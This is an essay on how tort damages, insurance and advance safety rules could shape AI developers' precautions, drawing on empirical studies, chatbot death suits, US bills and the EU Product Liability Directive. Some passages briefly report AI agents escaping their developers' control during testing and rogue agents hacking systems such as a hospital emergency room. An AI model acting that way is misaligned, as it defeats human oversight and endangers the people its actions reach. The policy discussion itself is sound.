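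### When higher damages cost lives

Damages can also cause deaths if they raise the price of things that keep people safe. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental deaths other than road deaths across American states from 1981 to 2000, adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption and other differences. In their main estimates, state limits on liability were together associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

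Rubin and Shepherd suggest three explanations. A company that expects to pay damages adds them to its prices, so some people go without a medicine or a smoke alarm. Insurance may become so expensive that doctors move away or give up risky work. One study they cite found that limits on malpractice suits increased the supply of emergency doctors by about 11.5%. People may also take more care of themselves if they expect less compensation. Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which explanation mattered most.

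The same thing could happen with the medical AI system. Suppose it catches enough early illness to save two of its 10,000 patients a year. The $60,000 safeguard prevents 0.01 deaths a year on average and adds $6 to each patient's bill. If 1% of patients stop using the system because of the higher price, that causes 0.02 more deaths a year, twice as many as the safeguard prevents. A hospital or insurer could avoid this by paying the $6 for each patient.

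The evidence that this happened in practice is fragile. States' death rates were already moving in different directions before they changed their laws, and most of the results shrink or disappear once the calculation allows each state its own trend:

| Limit on liability | Change in accidental deaths, main estimate | Allowing for each state's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
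| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling juries about those payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

Limits on product liability account for nearly 17,000 of the lives apparently saved, but their effect is close to zero in the second column. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths, and many of those would never have led to a lawsuit.

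Only one result in the second column meets the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and it supports the view that liability deters harm. When courts deduct what the victim's own insurance paid from the award, the injurer may pay nothing, and deaths rise. Rubin and Shepherd would therefore still make the injurer pay, and let the victim's insurer recover its money from the injurer.

### Firms that could not pay

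Two studies of companies too small to pay for the damage they might cause have clearer results. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond or similar security, so that money would be available if the operator went bankrupt. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered start to study its effects. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose their date.

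In a normal year about 10% of operators left the industry. The rule raised that by 5 to 7 percentage points, and most of the extra departures were small firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and departing firms abandoned about 65% fewer unplugged wells. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69%. American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers hardly changed. The theory of the judgment-proof firm predicts this, since those drillers already had plenty to lose.

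The blowout figure is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular firms, so he compared blowouts across Texas before and after the law. Using Louisiana as a comparison, he found a 51% fall. He also checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Part of the improvement came from the worst operators leaving rather than from more careful drilling, but the public benefits either way.

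Large companies can still get around such rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells often pass to low-revenue companies, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly license a risky system to a small company and leave that company to face the claims.

The other study concerns underground fuel tanks, mostly at petrol stations. Federal rules required the owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered the cost, and owners typically paid a flat fee of about $100 a tank, however old or rusty it was. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after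 the change:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal rules were also forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million in cleanup costs at $125,000 a leak.

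The effect came through insurers' prices. In 2004, the insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Installing the better tank cost about $3,000 more but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years. Owners had a reason to choose it even if they never thought about a lawsuit, because the insurer charged them for that distant risk every year.

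Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. Many tank records also lacked an installation date, though this did not affect the count of leaks. A bigger limitation here is that the study compares insurance priced by risk with a fund that charged everyone the same, not liability with no liability. It is good evidence that a government that covers AI disasters for a flat fee will get more of them than one that charges careless developers more.

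### Chatbot companies after the death suits

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies. Their products have changed since families began to sue, but much else was happening at the same time:

| Date | Change | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces content limits for minors and pop-ups directing users to a suicide helpline | Megan Garcia sues over her son's death |
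| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raine family sues in August, and the Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and US senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
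| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating ChatGPT users' ages to limit what minors see | Seven more suits against OpenAI in November, and California's law takes effect |

The timing suggests the lawsuits influenced the companies. OpenAI promised parental controls within a week of the Raine suit and introduced them within five weeks. The companies also had growing reason to expect to pay damages. Stan reports that courts have rejected chatbot makers' attempts to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

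But the suits may have changed what the firms did through publicity rather than damages. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate in September 2025, and parents who saw the news could stop their children from using the products. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI also had reason to please the attorneys general of California and Delaware that autumn. It needed them to accept its restructuring plan, and they had written to it in September with concerns about young users.

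Meta is a useful comparison because it was not known to be defending a suit over a chatbot death. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after a Reuters investigation into how its chatbots talked to children. This suggests that publicity and politics at least partly explain why firms adopted such safeguards. If they were the main reason, doubling the damages for a death might have changed very little.

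The causes are also hard to separate in principle. The suits helped produce the publicity and the legislation. California's law in turn adds to liability, because it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Some changes may also have had commercial reasons. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the suits, from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that few people still chose it.

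Company filings do not settle whether liability changes what firms do. Microsoft was already warning investors in its 2018 annual report that flawed AI could lead to legal liability, years before anyone sued over a chatbot death. But lawyers include such warnings partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, and a warning is not evidence that anyone made the product safer. Insurers' terms provide little more evidence so far. Insurers have mainly responded to AI by excluding it from coverage, which gives a developer less help than Zurich's price list gave the owner of a petrol station.

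A better test would measure harm instead of counting new features. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many conversations, an outside researcher with access to the records could check whether a company's answers improved after a suit, and whether they improved more than the answers of companies that had not been sued.

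### Rare disasters

Hospital injuries and leaking tanks happen thousands of times a year, so insurers can learn which precautions work and researchers can see whether the law made a difference. Deaths involving self-driving cars or medical chatbots may become common enough to study in the same way, but catastrophes will not. If better incentives cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the incentives had worked.

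The Texas study is probably the closest to frontier AI. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay the damages for an ordinary death, as a large driller could, so making it buy insurance would change little. In a disaster that costs several trillion dollars, it would be like a small driller, unable to pay in full. But the tank owners needed only $1 million of cover for each leak, and the premium depended on things an inspector could check in an afternoon.

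Frontier developers also have reasons to be careless that petrol station owners don't. They are racing for market share, and Trout points out that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors can copy the results, and that it may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. A company in that position may accept some risk of future bankruptcy to keep up with its competitors.

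A developer may also misjudge the risk. In the earlier example, a developer with $1 trillion at stake could spend $3 billion on precautions that would save it $5 billion on average. If its founders are overconfident and put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, they expect to save only $500 million and don't take the precautions. An insurer could correct the mistake by charging for the full 1% risk, but only if it could judge the risk better than the founders.

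## Deciding how much to leave to damages

A government can set safety rules in advance instead of charging for harm afterwards. It can require a precaution, inspect for it and fine a company that skips it, even if no one has been hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between rules and liability.

How much to leave to damages depends partly on who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it. Suppose a hospital group and a small clinic both use the medical AI system. Each year it has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone at the hospital group and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the clinic. At $14.2 million a death, the $60,000 safeguard prevents $142,000 of expected harm at the hospital group but only $14,200 at the clinic. A developer that knew these risks and faced full damages would install it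 only at the hospital group. An agency that could not tell the two sites apart would have to require it at both or at neither. Sometimes the agency knows more, for example because it collects accident reports from a whole industry.

Shavell also asked whether the injurer can pay for the harm and whether it may escape suit, perhaps because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it. Either problem weakens damages and strengthens the case for rules. His remaining consideration, administrative cost, often favors liability, because courts spend money only after someone is hurt, while inspectors also have to visit careful companies.

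The answers change with the size of the harm:

| | A single death | Thousands of deaths | A harm that ends the legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Usually the developer | The developer knows its own system, but an agency can compare companies | The developer knows its own system, but nobody can estimate the risk well |
| Can the injurer pay? | Yes, if it is large | Only in part | No |
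| May it escape suit? | Seldom after a car crash, often after bad advice from a chatbot | Seldom after a sudden disaster, often if the deaths are scattered | Always |
| Which is cheaper to run? | Damages | Perhaps rules, if they cover only a few large developers | Only rules can work |
| Better choice | Damages | Both | Rules |

The considerations conflict most over the largest harms. A frontier developer knows more about its models than any agency does, which favours liability. But it could not pay for a catastrophe and might never face a court, so liability may give it little financial reason to act on what it knows.

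Shavell thought a government could use both rules and damages. Rules can set a minimum, and damages can give companies that pose unusual risks a reason to do more. This works only if companies that follow the rules can still be sued. If installing the $60,000 safeguard ended its liability, the developer would have no financial reason to look for ways to reduce the remaining 4 in 100 risk.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

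In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should have an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI, mostly filling gaps until governments had built a system of regulation. According to Weil, who replied in Lawfare, they doubted that tort could deal with very large harms and worried that strict liability might hinder innovation. They also thought that courts might adapt too slowly and that some developers would misjudge the risk and carry on regardless.

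Weil thinks tort liability should be the main way to manage AI risk. He contrasts AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon dioxide because it knows roughly how much damage each ton does, but nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station. With AI, it is hard to measure how much a developer's decision adds to the risk, but often easier to trace a harm to a particular system. That makes it more practical to charge developers for the harm afterwards than to tax the risk beforehand.

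Weil points out that regulators need the same risk estimates as a jury, but earlier and with less information. This also counts against relying on rules. An agency must also estimate the cost of compliance, and even a capable one will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Weil accepts that some rules are clearly worth having, but expects developers facing full liability to take most of the precautions those rules would require anyway.

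Weil's best argument is that strict liability rewards developers for discovering new precautions, since they must pay for any harm they fail to prevent. Rules and negligence liability can spread known safety practices, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. This is also why he rejects the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, as a model. Engineers knew how to make a reactor safe, so regulators could write adequate rules. He thinks the only rule that could ensure AI safety is a ban on models above a certain level of capability.

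Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance to deal with slow courts, and would require insurance to deal with developers who misjudge the risk. A developer could not release a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself.

That requirement brings Weil closer to his opponents than the word "centrepiece" suggests. An insurer that can stop a release does much of a regulator's job and, like a regulator, has to estimate the risk before the system fails. Weil concedes that the arrangement is partly a hybrid. It also depends on insurers being willing to sell the coverage, and many are now excluding AI from their policies.

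Weil does not rely on liability for every problem. A company may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers however much it would owe in damages, so he would accept some security rules and government help. Liability also works poorly if developers move to countries that do not enforce American judgments, or if a government takes over AI development. And some harms give rise to no legal claim. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and its rushed system injures someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable, so Weil thinks open models may need direct regulation.

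### Benefits the developer does not receive

Charging AI developers for all the harm they cause could stop projects that would do more good than harm, because developers receive only part of the benefit. Rivals copy their ideas, and customers often gain far more than they pay. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit from technological advances over the previous half-century.

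Suppose the medical AI system, with the safeguard installed, produces $1 million of benefits a year, of which the developer keeps $400,000 as profit before damages. The remaining 4 in 100 risk of a death amounts to an expected harm of $568,000 a year. The system's benefits exceed its expected harm by $432,000, but a developer paying full damages would lose an average of $168,000 a year and withdraw the system.

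One solution is to charge the developer for only half of the harm, so that it pays $284,000 a year and makes a profit of $116,000. But suppose its engineers find a further check that costs $100,000 a year and cuts the risk from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. The check would prevent $142,000 of expected harm but save the developer only $71,000 in damages, so the developer would not use it.

Weil proposes subsidising the benefits while still charging for the harm. With a $200,000 subsidy and full liability, the developer would make $32,000 a year without the check and $74,000 with it, so it would keep the system running and make it safer.

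The subsidy is clearly better in this example, but the government has to know which systems deserve one and how much to pay. Estimating the benefits may be as hard as estimating the risks. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, though he accepts that they may be too small or badly targeted. Legislators may also find weaker liability more tempting for the poor reason that a subsidy appears in the budget, while the losses left with victims do not. Weil thinks reducing liability makes sense only if full liability would destroy benefits to others that outweigh the risk it removes, and if there is no better way to reward those benefits.

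### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides want some liability and some rules, so much of their disagreement is about whether dangerous AI systems would usually injure a few people before causing a catastrophe. If they would, courts will get the cases that Weil's near-miss awards require. Otherwise, only measures imposed beforehand can change what the developer does.

Incident records would help settle this. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which suggests that warnings are common. An agency that receives incident reports can act on an escape that injured nobody, while a court has to wait for a claimant with a loss. Frequent warnings that hurt no one would therefore strengthen the case for regulation more than the case for near-miss damages.

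The two sides also disagree about how much outsiders can learn about a model's dangers. Independent evaluators could rank models by danger before release, and researchers could later check whether the models ranked most dangerous caused the most incidents. If the rankings were accurate, an agency could base rules on them. If only the developers' staff could tell which models were dangerous, it would make more sense to charge developers for harm and let them choose the precautions.

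Weil's assumption that developers respond to expected damages would be harder to test than the same assumption about hospitals. Researchers have compared hospital injuries across states, but they could not easily do the same for AI because developers mostly sell the same models in every state.

Weil has the better argument about ordinary deaths that families can trace to an AI system. His argument is weaker about catastrophes, because awarding damages for near misses would require changes to punitive damages that American courts have not made. Until courts make those changes, relying mainly on tort would leave most of the catastrophic risk unpriced.

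### Proposals in Congress

American politicians are having a similar argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Weil, by contrast, thinks existing law has large gaps. He warned in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable.

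Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already do much of what is needed. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

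Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed something close to this. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

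The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues for such a law because families cannot easily prove carelessness when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory. The group also says that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model.

Strict liability would help more families win, but it would not by itself raise the award for a death. The final bill would also need a higher measure of damages, such as the value of a statistical life, to make the developer buy the $60,000 safeguard.

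Trahan proposes rules set in advance as well as liability. In June she published a draft of these rules, the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions. The reports and audits could also give families evidence. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

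In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ohm told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI agents because they require proof of intent. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for the two kinds of company:

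- The operator of an agent would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.
- The developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Before introducing the bill, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless design". The test 葉 describes for developers is broader because it covers ordinary carelessness. It also brings back the Hand formula, since whether a safeguard is reasonable depends on the value a court puts on the deaths it would prevent.

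The bill may do little for the families of people who die. Hawley gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Under the existing hacking law, someone who suffers "damage or loss" can sue for compensation, but the law defines those terms mainly as harm to computers and the cost of repairing it. The hospital could recover its repair costs much more easily than a patient's family could recover for a death. Unless the bill widens this remedy, the family would still need a wrongful death claim under state law.

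Another Senate proposal could put those state claims at risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Families could lose their damages altogether if the override covered ordinary tort claims and they could not sue under the federal duty, but awards for a death would stay as they are if it covered only state safety rules.

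The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI systems, takes a narrower approach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help families when a cancer appears long after the bad advice.

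### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block some AI models before release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to stop the release.

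TechSpot joked that, under the threshold, killing 49 people apparently isn't a problem. The threshold is easier to defend if damages are adequate for disasters that fall below it. At $14.2 million per death, damages for 49 deaths would total $696 million, which a leading developer could pay and would want to avoid. At the $1.74 million that courts might award for the 40-year-old, the total would be only about $85 million. Blocking a release can prevent deaths, but it does not compensate anyone or correct the low awards for smaller disasters.

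The draft also does not cover some large harms. In the earlier bowel cancer example, the medical AI system caused 500 extra deaths, ten times the threshold. But the government could not use this power to block the system, because bad medical advice is not a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Without records of the system's advice, the families' claims would also fail.

### The new European directive

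The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes the maker strictly liable for defects, though the claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

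The directive makes that easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Rules set in advance can therefore help a family win damages later. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

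People can normally claim for up to ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A cancer diagnosed in the eleventh year could therefore still lead to a claim. English families will not benefit, because Britain has left the EU and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 keeps its ten-year limit.

The directive also drops the 1985 law's option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. Germany had set its cap at €85 million, which would pay for only a handful of deaths at the value American regulators use for a life.

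It does much less to change the price of one death. Countries must require compensation for all the resulting financial losses, but they decide whether grief is compensated and by how much. German courts often award a bereaved relative around €10,000, while Italian courts can award a parent more than €300,000 for the loss of a child. A developer could therefore owe far more if its faulty system killed a child in Milan rather than in Munich.

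Developers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed this defence. This defence weakens the incentive Weil values most, which is to discover dangers and precautions that nobody yet knows about.

The developer of a medical chatbot might argue that its advice is information, not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a woman who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A family suing over a chatbot's advice would reply that the software behind it is a product and was defective. The new directive counts software as a product but not information, so courts will have to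 decide whether to treat fatal advice from an AI system as information or as the result of defective software.
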